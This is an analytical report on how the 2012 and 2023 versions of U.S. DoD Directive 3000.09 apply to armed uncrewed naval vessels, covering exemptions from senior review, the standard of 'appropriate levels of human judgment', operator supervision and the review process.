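Many anti-ship missiles fly a few meters above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. Radio waves bend slightly downward in the atmosphere, so engineers usually calculate the radar horizon as if the Earth's radius were a third larger than it is, or about 8,500 km. From a height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*, the horizon is about √(2*Rh*) away. With the larger radius, this comes to 4.12√*h* km when *h* is in meters. A radar at height *h*₁ can detect a missile at height *h*₂ once their horizons meet, at a distance in kilometers of about

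4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

A radar on a 10-meter mast therefore detects a missile flying at 5 meters at a range of about 22 km, since 4.12 × (3.16 + 2.24) ≈ 22.2. At 306 meters per second, about 90% of the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 73 seconds later. A small boat has less warning than a large warship because its radar is lower, as the table shows for a missile at the same height.

| Radar height | Detection distance | Time to impact at 306 m/s | Time to impact at 900 m/s |
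|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 16 km | 53 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 10 m | 22 km | 73 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 20 m | 28 km | 90 seconds | 31 seconds |

The crew has even less time to decide. Suppose a ship with the 10-meter mast must hit the slower missile when the missile is 10 km away, using an interceptor that averages 900 meters per second. The missile reaches that point 40 seconds after detection, and the interceptor needs 11 seconds to get there, so the crew has 29 seconds to decide and launch. If four missiles arrive together, an operator who approves each shot has about seven seconds per missile. The directive calls such attacks "time-critical" and "saturation" attacks, but its glossary defines neither term.

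Phalanx, a 20-millimeter rotary gun with its own search and tracking radars, is the last layer of defense on many American warships. In automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, identifies those that threaten the ship, and fires. Its range is only about a mile, and a missile traveling at 306 meters per second covers the last 1.5 km in about five seconds, so the crew's main decision is whether to switch on automatic mode.

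Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's destroyers, defends a much wider area than Phalanx by connecting a powerful radar and computers to the ship's missiles. Its crew can approve each shot or let it engage contacts that meet criteria they set in advance, such as speed and heading, unless someone intervenes. In their automatic modes, Phalanx and Aegis are both operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems.

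Defensive guns sometimes hit the wrong target. In 1996 a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived.

### What the 2012 text exempted

The 2012 version of the directive exempted human-supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they were used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covered only the static defense of manned installations and the "onboard defense of manned platforms", and it did not allow "selecting humans as targets".

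A destroyer's own Phalanx met these conditions, but the same gun on an uncrewed vessel did not, even if sailors on a nearby ship were watching it and could switch it off. An uncrewed vessel that fired to protect a destroyer also fell outside the exemption, because its weapon was not onboard the ship it was defending. The Navy could have built either system only with senior approval or a waiver.

The 2012 directive gave no reason for the limit. One likely reason is that a crew can shut the system down manually. Another is that protecting a crew justifies a greater risk of an unintended engagement than protecting an uncrewed vessel does.

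An uncrewed vessel could defend itself in one way without senior review. Both versions of the directive exempt non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, so the vessel's software could try to jam a missile's radar seeker.

The 2012 limit was awkward for vessels that sometimes carry a few crew, as the Navy expected its Large Unmanned Surface Vehicle to do. The glossary classed a platform as unmanned if its operator was not aboard, so a vessel carrying two mechanics was still unmanned if the person controlling its weapons was on a destroyer. The Navy planned to give the large vessel no means of firing its weapons from aboard, so it would always have counted as unmanned, even with crew on it.

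The glossary's definition depends on where the operator is, and a program office that ignored it would have been taking a risk. There is still some case for treating a ship with mechanics living aboard as manned. The directive never defined "manned", such a ship is manned in ordinary English, and a missile hit would endanger the mechanics as much as any other crew.

Even on the generous reading, the exemption would have applied only while the mechanics were aboard. If the Navy had planned to keep the gun in automatic mode after they left, it would have needed senior review. The Navy could have avoided that review by disabling automatic mode whenever the vessel was empty, but then the mode would have been unavailable on the dangerous missions for which the Navy would most want to remove the crew.

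Congress has since pushed the Navy toward vessels that never carry a crew. A clause in the negotiated defense bill for fiscal year 2026 bars construction contracts for the first Modular Attack Surface Craft until the Navy secretary certifies that the craft will be "purpose-built unmanned" and need no "human support systems", according to Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option*. The Navy later cancelled the competition for that craft, and the clause names no other, so a successor could still be built with crew quarters.

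### Firing to protect a crewed ship

The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 widens the exemption for defending crewed platforms, which had covered only onboard defense, to include "onboard and/or networked defense". The weapon no longer has to be on the ship it protects. An uncrewed vessel can therefore, without senior review, launch interceptors at missiles heading for a destroyer, using data from the destroyer or anything else in the network. Operators must still supervise the weapon, its targets must be equipment, and the incoming attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack.

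Scharre reads the networked wording as expanding what the military may do without review. That expansion is useful to the Navy. For example, a destroyer with radar 20 meters above the water might detect a sea-skimming missile 28 km away, 90 seconds before impact. An uncrewed vessel 20 km closer to the attacker, with radar on a 10-meter mast, would detect the same missile when it is 42 km from the destroyer. That gives the destroyer 138 seconds, and the vessel may be able to shoot first.

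The exemption still requires "local defense", but "local" makes more sense as a description of what the weapon protects than of where the weapon is. If a launcher 20 km away were excluded as not local, the word "networked" would add little to the exemption. The 2023 text sets no maximum distance for either the weapon or what it protects.

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a pending U.S. Senate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2, would define local defense as the defense of a specifically defined area or "a high-value physical asset" for a specifically defined period approved for the system. A vessel guarding a destroyer would meet the asset criterion at any distance, but the Navy could not leave the vessel's weapon in automatic mode indefinitely.

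Networked defense might also cover merchant ships. The exemption protects "platforms with onboard personnel" and does not require them to be warships, so an uncrewed escort could perhaps shoot down missiles aimed at a tanker. But "personnel" may not include a merchant crew, since the military often uses the word for its own people. The 2012 term, "manned platforms", applied more clearly to a tanker.

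### Firing to protect the vessel itself

Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) is new in the 2023 text. It exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons from senior review if they protect "operationally deployed" uncrewed vehicles and vessels, either remotely piloted or autonomous, and select only materiel targets. The weapon can be on the vessel it defends, a crewed ship or another uncrewed vessel, because the paragraph does not specify a location.

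According to Scharre, the Pentagon can now put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle "without any special approval". That is true of senior review, but the weapon still needs the ordinary approvals for a new weapon, including tests and a legal review. If the Navy also intended the system to select and attack enemy ships offensively, the exemption for defensive use would not cover that.

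Scharre also noticed that the new paragraph lacks the phrase about local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks, and called the omission interesting without explaining it. The omission is probably deliberate, since the directive's flow chart mentions such attacks in its question about crewed platforms and installations but not in its question about uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

The omission matters most for slow threats. Seen from a 10-meter mast, a speedboat 2 meters tall comes over the horizon at about 19 km. At 40 knots it needs 15 minutes to arrive, so an operator with a working link has time to look at it and decide whether to fire. An autonomous weapon that fired on this boat at long range appears to be exempt if it was protecting an uncrewed vessel. It would not be exempt if it was protecting a crewed destroyer, because a lone boat 15 minutes away is neither a saturation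 attack nor, on any normal reading, a time-critical one.

The directive gives software more freedom to protect a machine than to protect sailors, which is odd because the people in the approaching boat face the same risk either way. The rule may reflect threats that an empty vessel faces and a crewed ship does not, such as being quietly towed away. It may also reflect an expectation that one operator would look after several vessels. Neither explains why the weapon should be able to fire on its own when the operator has 15 minutes to decide.

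The 2023 text mostly removes the old difficulty for vessels that sometimes carry crew. A mechanic counts as "onboard personnel", wherever the weapon's operator is, and when the mechanic leaves, paragraph 1.2.d.(3) can apply instead. A self-steering vessel with mechanics aboard seems to qualify under both provisions, in which case the Navy could rely on the broader one.

The table compares the two texts for a supervised weapon that selects only equipment.

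| Defensive use | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| A destroyer's own gun shoots down a missile aimed at the ship | Exempt | Exempt |
| An uncrewed vessel shoots down a missile aimed at a destroyer | Senior review | Exempt as networked defense |
| An uncrewed vessel on deployment shoots down a missile aimed at itself | Senior review | Exempt |
| An uncrewed vessel fires on a distant speedboat that is approaching a destroyer | Senior review | Senior review, unless the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack |
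| An uncrewed vessel on deployment fires on a distant speedboat that is approaching the vessel | Senior review | Probably exempt |
| An uncrewed vessel searches for enemy missile boats before they can attack | Senior review | Senior review, unless "defending" has a very broad meaning |

### Whether a remote operator can really supervise

Both new provisions depend on operator supervision, which a vessel probably loses when its link fails. When the link works, the operators must still be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If a gun opens fire five seconds before impact, that is hard even for someone on the same ship. An operator ashore must also wait for the picture to arrive and for the command to travel back.

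The operator can still act before the gun fires, for example by switching it to a mode that waits for approval when a friendly helicopter is due. The definition requires only the ability to intervene and terminate engagements, so a cut-off switch and good information about nearby traffic may be enough. But if the first burst could bring down an airliner, a switch that works only after that burst is too late to satisfy the definition.

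Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control, because military AI shortens the time available to intervene. Operators of a supervised defensive weapon do not even approve its shots. The usual justification is that a slower system would lose the ship. This argument is strong for a destroyer with several hundred people aboard but weaker for an empty vessel, where waiting for a person may mean losing a hull and some missiles.

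In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire and warned that foreign adversaries could deliberately trigger it by manipulating hastily fielded systems (Gallego, 2026). The letter covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but automatic defenses are an obvious target because they react to whatever the enemy shows them. An enemy could fly a cheap drone past an uncrewed vessel at the speed and height of a missile to draw the vessel's fire toward an allied ship.

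### What "operationally deployed" excludes

The exemption for uncrewed vessels applies only to those that are "operationally deployed". The 2023 glossary does not define this phrase, and the flow chart omits it. The phrase most likely excludes a vessel tied up at its home port or working on a test range, because the glossary's definition of fielding contrasts operational use with "testing, exercises, or experiments".

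An exemption depends on intended use, so the Navy must decide in advance when crews may switch on the automatic mode. The weapon can qualify if the Navy plans to use the mode only on deployments, but leaving it on at a pier in San Diego needs senior approval. Commanders then have to follow the same limits.

A deployed vessel that stops for fuel in a foreign harbor is a harder case. The exemption seems to apply because the vessel is still on deployment, but ferries and fishing boats surround it. Gillibrand's Senate bill would not help much. It defines "operational deployment" to include any real-world military activity other than testing, training and similar work in a controlled environment, so it would cover the harbor stop. The directive's general limits on the area and conditions of an engagement are the better safeguard, if commanders set them tightly.

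### Whether a crewed boat is a materiel target

A crewed attack boat is almost certainly a materiel target. The 2023 directive takes its definition of "materiel" from the department's dictionary, and past editions of that dictionary included ships and aircraft in the term. Scharre describes it as the military's term for equipment as opposed to people, and his examples are aircraft and vehicles, which usually have people inside. If having a crew made a target ineligible, the exemption for crewed ships would not allow Aegis to engage a piloted bomber automatically, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended.

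Scharre thinks the change from "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" to "materiel targets" simplified the wording without changing its substance. The old wording shows more clearly that the rule restricts what the weapon may select as a target and does not protect everyone the weapon might kill. Gillibrand's bill takes the same approach, listing a "military vessel" among materiel targets and excluding only "an individual".

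The distinction between targeting a boat and targeting the people aboard is thin when the boat is small and open. Five people in a speedboat are unlikely to survive gunfire that destroys it, and software that recognizes a hostile boat by the armed figures on deck is using those people to pick the target. The software would still be selecting the boat, so it would probably remain within the exemption, but this is unlikely to satisfy someone who believes that machines should never decide to kill people.

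The limit does matter when people leave their equipment. If an enemy crew comes alongside an uncrewed vessel and climbs aboard, an exempt weapon could select their boat as a target, but not the boarders. Nor could it select a swimmer attaching an explosive to the hull. A weapon that could select these people on its own would need senior approval. An operator could still select the boarders as targets, because that would be semi-autonomous use.

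A militia may pack a fishing boat with explosives and use it as a weapon near harmless civilian boats. All are equipment in the everyday sense, so the word "materiel" does little to protect the harmless ones. The law of war and the directive's rules against unintended engagements protect them instead.

### How far ahead of an attack defense begins

The exemption for crewed ships covers weapons that "intercept attempted" attacks. A missile in flight plainly qualifies. An aircraft beginning its attack run arguably does too, because the attempt is under way. An enemy frigate that is within range but has done nothing does not qualify, however dangerous it might become.

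Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) uses only the word "defending", which leaves room for a weapon that fires at a ship whose fire-control radar locks onto the vessel, or at a boat that keeps approaching after warnings. American rules of engagement allow units to respond to hostile intent as well as hostile acts, so a commander may see both examples as ordinary self-defense. But software has to infer people's intent from only their movements and signals.

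A sensible reading of defense requires some sign of an attack on a vessel the weapon is protecting, though a missile need not already be in the air. If defense had no such limit, the Navy could hunt frigates 200 km away without senior review, because any enemy warship with long-range missiles threatens an uncrewed vessel. The main rule on autonomous weapons would then hardly apply to armed vessels. The directive does not state this limit, and a revised version should.

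Just Security argues that, on a natural reading, the directive does not currently authorize any offensive fully autonomous weapon. That fairly describes which weapons avoid review, but the rule does not use the word "offensive", and senior officials may approve such a weapon. The article also mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to create autonomous armed jet skis. A jet ski with a supervised gun that fires only on boats attacking it could be exempt, but it would need review if the Navy sent it out to find and attack boats by itself.

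### Views on the exemptions

Critics have accepted a defensive exemption more readily than the rest of the directive. Human Rights Watch complained that the directive distinguishes weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people mainly by loosening the rules for the former, but it conceded that the exemption for time-critical and saturation attacks "may be legitimate". It mistakenly called the exempt weapons semi-autonomous, when they are supervised autonomous weapons. Its concession concerns the wording for crewed platforms and installations, so it might not accept the broader exemption for empty vessels.

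Pentagon officials have defended the revision in general terms. Hicks, who approved it, said it would help keep the United States a leader in safety and in developing and deploying new systems, according to Klare. Her statement does not explain why weapons that protect empty vessels have fewer limits. Outsiders also cannot easily find out whether the Navy has relied on the exemption. A spokesperson said in September 2023 that the department could not comment on the review process for "any particular weapon system", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

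Some senators want firmer rules. Section 3 of Gillibrand's bill would treat operator-supervised autonomous weapons as a high-consequence use of AI, so an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would generally have to approve them in writing before operational deployment. For a defensive gun on an uncrewed vessel, this would restore much of the scrutiny that the 2023 exemption removed. It would also cover such guns on crewed warships, which were already exempt in 2012.

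The Senate Armed Services Committee took a milder approach in its defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on June 10. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the bill would write the directive's existing review process into law. It would also require supervision by operators, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms "to enable manual control". On a vessel with nobody aboard, manual control would have to come over the same kind of link that an enemy would be trying to jam. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered final passage of the Senate provisions uncertain.

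## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Every armed uncrewed vessel must meet the directive's standard for human judgment, even if it needs no senior review. The Department of Defense's 2023 text requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard applies both to a defensive gun that qualifies for an exemption from senior review and to a launcher whose operator picks every target. The deputy secretary's waiver for urgent military need covers only the senior review and its checks, so the standard still applies.

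The standard requires the weapon's design to *allow* people to exercise judgment. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The judgment also concerns "the use of force", which is broader than the choice of each target. Both commanders and operators can exercise this judgment. A vessel that selects its own targets can therefore meet the standard if a commander made an informed decision to send it.

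### What "appropriate" means

Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate" or requires a "human in the loop". Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, says the office deliberately left out that phrase. By his account, the standard calls for an informed human decision before the use of force, with a person accountable for it, but not a decision about every shot.

Some senior officers have believed that Pentagon policy requires a person to authorize engagements. Gregory Allen gave two examples from 2021 in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a person "within the decision cycle" to authorize an engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a similar claim about lethal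 attacks on people. Allen wrote that no Pentagon policy contained such a rule, and noted that the directive exempted some counter-drone weapons from senior review.

The fullest official explanation of the phrase is the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation, and even between functions of the same weapon. The paper says less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate, and gives the examples of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The paper predates the 2023 version of the directive, but its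 explanation still applies because the department kept the sentence about human judgment almost word for word.

The American paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, if he or she only presses a button reflexively to approve strikes that the software recommends. Automating basic tasks can also improve judgment by giving the operator more time to understand the situation. On this reading, an autonomous vessel could meet the standard, while a semi-autonomous one could fail it if the operator ashore has a fire button but no time to think.

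### What a vessel needs in practice

The directive's more specific requirements mostly determine what the standard means in practice. The table applies them to an armed vessel. The examples in the right column are inferences, since the directive has no separate rules for ships.

| Requirement | What it could mean on a vessel |
|---|---|
| Engagements stay within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended | The weapons lock when the vessel leaves its assigned area, even if an enemy is falsifying its satellite position |
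| The interface is understandable, shows the system's status and makes clear who does what | The screen shows whether the gun will wait for approval or fire by itself |
| Operators have clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | An operator can switch off automatic fire and leave the radar and steering running |
| The Navy certifies that operators have the necessary training | Operators know which civilian boats the software tends to mistake for targets, and in what weather |
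| Tests are realistic and include an enemy who adapts | The test enemy uses decoys, hides among fishing boats and changes tactics after each trial |

The requirement to show who does what is new in the 2023 text. It matters on a vessel with several modes, because an operator who wrongly believes the gun needs approval to fire will not intervene in time.

Training also has a practical justification. The 2018 American paper cites studies of accidents in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Operator error often caused such failures, and better training and closer adherence to procedures could have prevented them. The directive requires the services to certify operators and review their training periodically, with no exception for contractors.

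The Pentagon is still organizing this workforce. A November 30, 2026 memo set December 4 as the date for directing the services on career fields for robotics, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Vessel operators may already be well trained without their own career field, but a permanent one would make it easier to keep experienced people.

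After the first vessels enter service, the directive requires further tests when the software changes, and monitoring to determine when a new operating environment makes more tests necessary. If the Navy wanted to send new target-recognition software to a vessel halfway through a deployment, it would have to test the update first. A vessel that had performed well in the open Pacific might need new trials before it operated among the tankers and dhows of the Persian Gulf.

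Weapons that use AI must also comply with the department's ethical principles for AI. One of these requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". If a vessel is out of radio contact, only an automatic safeguard could do this. The principle does not specify how quickly the safeguard must act or what it must detect.

### What changed in 2023

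Human Rights Watch criticized a change in the directive's wording about tests. The 2012 procedures were meant to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimize failures. The 2023 version requires measures that provide "sufficient confidence" of this, a phrase that appears six times in the new version and never in the old one. Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, took the new wording as a signal that designers who methodically check off the requirements can expect approval.

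The new phrase is weaker, but it is also more realistic, since no test program can ensure that a weapon will never fail. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For testers to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*, they need about 3/*p* flawless trials:

- about 300 trials to show fewer than one error in 100 engagements
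- about 3,000 trials to show fewer than one error in 1,000

The Navy cannot fire 3,000 missiles to test one vessel, so it would have to rely heavily on simulation. The results would be even less reliable if the enemy adapted, because the trials would no longer represent actual combat. The main weakness of "sufficient confidence" is that the directive does not specify how much is sufficient. It makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

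The directive became stricter in 2023, when it added an area limit and other constraints to the 2012 time limit. With only a six-hour limit, a boat chasing a target at 30 knots could travel 180 nautical miles, perhaps into a neutral country's waters. An area limit would stop it at the edge of the permitted area. Another constraint could rule out attacks when the sea is too rough for the boat's cameras to identify anything.

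Human Rights Watch welcomed the area limit, describing it as a condition that designs must meet before formal development. The limit is also in the directive's general policy, so it applies even to vessels exempt from senior review.

### Judgment on a voyage of several weeks

The limits apply to engagements, not voyages, and the directive sets no maximum for either. According to Klare, the unarmed Sea Hunter can travel the open sea without a crew for months at a time. If a commander intended an armed vessel to hunt across a large area for three weeks, a vessel that did so would be within its limits. Whether anyone exercised appropriate judgment over its attacks would depend largely on when they made their decisions and what they knew.

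A commander who sets the mission has time to study intelligence, consult lawyers and choose the area carefully, but the intelligence goes out of date quickly at sea. If the area is a square 50 nautical miles on each side, a cargo ship at 15 knots can cross it in three hours and 20 minutes. In three weeks, the civilian traffic inside could change completely about 150 times.

Horowitz gives the example of a future uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends into a war zone to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft identifies and fires on the bombers by itself, and Horowitz considers the commander's authorization of the mission sufficient human judgment. The example closely parallels a hunting vessel, except that an aircraft's mission usually lasts hours. Horowitz also argues that autonomous weapons are easier to justify in a "cleaner" environment, and that software can identify ships and planes more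 reliably than it can judge whether a person is a combatant. His argument fits a short hunt in an empty stretch of ocean well, but it fits a three-week patrol across a shipping lane only if the commander regularly renews the authorization with fresh information about traffic.

The United States has openly defended weapons whose users do not know in advance what the weapons will attack. Its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), another submission to the United Nations talks, proposed conditions for using them lawfully. Users would have to consider which civilians were likely to be present "within the area and during the time" of the weapon's operation, and how reliably its software identifies military targets. They would also take feasible precautions, such as monitoring the weapon and issuing notices to mariners. These notices would protect merchant ships but also reveal to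 the enemy roughly where the vessel was looking for targets.

On a semi-autonomous vessel, an operator selects a particular ship during the voyage, using newer and more specific information than the commander had at the start. This makes the standard much easier to meet. The decision can still become outdated before the weapon arrives, and the 2018 American paper notes that an attack after a new ceasefire could count as an unintended engagement.

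An operator who decides at the moment of firing, as the Navy promised in 2023 for its large missile vessel, has the most recent information but may have only seconds to decide against an incoming missile. With Phalanx, Horowitz finds the human judgment earlier, in the commander's authorization and the operator's choice to switch on automatic mode. The operator of a gun on an uncrewed vessel would have to make that choice from another ship or from shore, relying entirely on the vessel's sensors and the network.

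### One operator and several vessels

The directive sets no limit on how many vessels one person may supervise, and the Navy wants control stations that can run several. Manufacturers promote having one operator command many systems. Just Security quotes Anduril's description of "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator".

An operator who approves contacts for several vessels can quickly run out of time. Suppose a careful look at one contact takes three minutes and each vessel flags two contacts an hour for approval. Ten vessels would then fill the operator's hour. If fighting starts and each vessel flags ten contacts an hour, two vessels would fill it. The practical limit is lower because contacts arrive in bunches and people need rest. An operator with eight vessels in that fight would have to approve contacts without studying them, which is the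 reflexive button-pressing that the United States said involves little judgment.

Supervising vessels that fire by themselves takes less effort per shot but is harder to do well. Even when supervisors have the time and communications link they need to intervene, a paper informed by the ICRC (2019) warns of automation bias (trusting the machine too readily), poor awareness of the situation, and a "moral buffer" (a sense of distance from the consequences). These problems are likely to get worse as one person supervises more vessels.

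One decision can sometimes cover several vessels well. An operator can select one enemy flotilla and assign eight vessels to attack it, and that single decision may get more thought than eight hurried ones. Covering several vessels with one decision is harder when they meet different contacts in different places. The rule on realistic testing should require the Navy to test operators with as many vessels as it plans to give them, in a fight as busy as the one it expects.

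### The dispute over vagueness

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The objection about who decides is only partly right, because three top officials decide whether a weapon's design meets the standard when it needs senior review. For exempt or semi-autonomous vessels, the Navy decides through its ordinary acquisition process and its commanders, and outsiders have little chance to examine those decisions. Klare adds that leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined has allowed American officials to insist for years that they are not building "killer robots".

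Many critics prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wanted governments to define the weapons of concern as those that operate without such control when "identifying, selecting and applying force to targets". On a strict reading, this definition would cover an explosive boat that hunts for any missile boat in an area, a weapon the directive permits after senior review. Human Rights Watch (2018) explained that countries add words such as "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to make sure that control is not illusory. The disagreement is therefore mainly over "control" versus "judgment". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it includes both the mental decision and the physical ability to act on it.

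Horowitz replies that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have, and that unguided weapons have even less. This is a good objection to the strictest version of the idea, since no one supervises the last seconds of most homing missiles, but a weaker one to looser versions. Holland Michel (2026) points out in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that some people think meaningful control requires a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who wrote part of the targeting software.

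Holland Michel also considers "meaningful" too vague and proposes "mindful" control, in which the user is attentive and decides deliberately. A kill switch that nobody touches would not be enough. One practical suggestion is an interface that makes operators check other sources for nearby civilians before they can approve an attack. This would suit an anti-ship strike when there is time for the check, but not defense against a missile 20 seconds away. The suggestion addresses the same problem as the American warning about reflexive approval, so the two sides are closer on this point than their slogans make them seem.

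The directive and supporters of meaningful human control are further apart on whether some decisions must always belong to people. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who support meaningful human control, treat the phrase as a placeholder that still needs to be defined. They want training and design that make human involvement effective, and rules that reserve certain forms of control for people alone. The directive meets much of the first demand through its requirements for interfaces, training and tests. It does not reserve any form of control for people alone, which the 2018 American paper calls "a deliberate decision" to permit weapons that make choices about targets.

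Others see less need to change the wording. Scharre (2017) told the United Nations talks that the term used mattered less than understanding why people should be involved in the use of force. Allen thought the 2012 directive got nearly all the most important details right but wanted the Pentagon to explain it better, perhaps in a handbook. His examples of confused officers support that advice, but they also show the harm in leaving the phrase unexplained for a decade.

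For one class of vessel, the Navy could limit how long an authorization to attack lasts, how large an area it covers and how many vessels one operator may supervise, then revise those limits as the technology improves. The United States argues that detailed international standards would soon be obsolete because the technology changes so fast. That is a reasonable argument against fixing numbers in a treaty, or even in a directive that covers many kinds of weapon systems, but it does not rule out limits the Navy can revise for a single class.

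The pending update to the directive could require such limits, but the White House memorandum that ordered it does not mention human judgment. Congress may act first. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defense bill.

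## What triggers senior review and how the review works

An armed uncrewed vessel needs senior review if the Navy intends it to select and attack targets by itself and none of the four exemptions covers that use. Three top officials must approve the vessel before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. No uncrewed vessel is publicly known to have gone through this process.

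### The flow chart

The 2023 version of the directive includes a one-page flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Suppose the Navy proposes a missile vessel whose operator normally picks each target. The vessel also has a hunting mode, in which its software attacks any missile boat in an assigned area. The table applies the chart to this vessel.

| Question | Answer for the hunting vessel | Change that would make the answer yes |
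|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or does the Navy intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? | No | The Navy removes the hunting mode |
| Is it a supervised system that attacks only equipment, to defend crewed ships or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks? | No | It only shoots down missiles heading for a destroyer, and operators can stop it |
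| Is it a supervised system that attacks only equipment, to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels? | No | It fires only to protect itself or another uncrewed vessel, and operators can stop it |
| Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | No | It carries a radar jammer instead of missiles |

A vessel needs senior review if the answer to all four of the chart's questions is no. A single yes exempts it from that review, but not from the ordinary acquisition process. If the reviewing officials do not approve the vessel, the chart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system."

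The chart works less well for a vessel with several weapons. Suppose an operator picks every target for a vessel's missiles, while a supervised gun defends the vessel automatically. Because it carries both, the vessel as a whole is neither purely semi-autonomous nor purely defensive, so a literal reading of the chart could require review even though each weapon would be exempt by itself. The sensible solution is to apply the chart to each weapon separately. That is harder if one combat system controls both, because the directive does not specify where one weapon system ends and another begins.

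### Documenting an exemption

Before 2023, a program could reach the fleet without anyone asking whether it needed senior review. Scharre describes this as a missing "box to check" in the acquisition process. The 2023 text fills this gap by requiring documentation of any claimed exemption at both stages. This requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so the Navy needs the documentation even for a boat whose operator selects every target.

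The directive does not specify who makes the determination or how detailed the written reasons must be. It also does not require anyone outside the program to check the result, or the department to publish it. A program office that wants to avoid a long review therefore has an incentive to describe its vessel as defensive or semi-autonomous.

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the department created in the 2023 text, is the main source of outside advice. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. The Navy and the other services have no seats, which should make the group's advice more independent. But a service or agency must ask before the group advises on whether a weapon needs review, and the group has no power to decide. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, said in Breaking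 Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* that the group's value would depend heavily on who sat on it and how the department used it.

### What the officials verify

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. In 2012, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and technology, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs handled both reviews. The department split the acquisition and technology post in two in 2018.

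Each of the three officials can block a vessel by withholding approval, because the directive does not provide for a majority vote. It also sets no deadline for a decision.

Before formal development, the officials mostly examine a design and a set of plans. Before fielding, they examine what tests have demonstrated.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it in the planned missions | Demonstrations have shown that the vessel, its procedures and its training allow it |
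| Limits on engagements | The design keeps attacks within the intended time, area and other limits | No separate item, though the directive's general policy still applies |
| Ships that are not targets | The design and the planned way of using it account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes them | The protections are in place, and the Navy is monitoring for new causes of failure |
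| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and the Navy can reprogram the vessel fast enough to correct bad behavior |
| Training and controls | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles | The vessel's use of AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

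The 2023 text added the check on risks to "non-targets", which Scharre considers important because it addresses the main worry about autonomous weapons. For a hunting vessel, the officials would presumably want to know how its software distinguishes a missile boat from a fishing boat of similar size, and whether the Navy plans to use the vessel near fishing grounds.

The officials examine that risk before the vessel is finished. The list for the later review has no matching item, which is odd because sea trials would provide much better evidence. The officials could still consider the risk under testing and human judgment.

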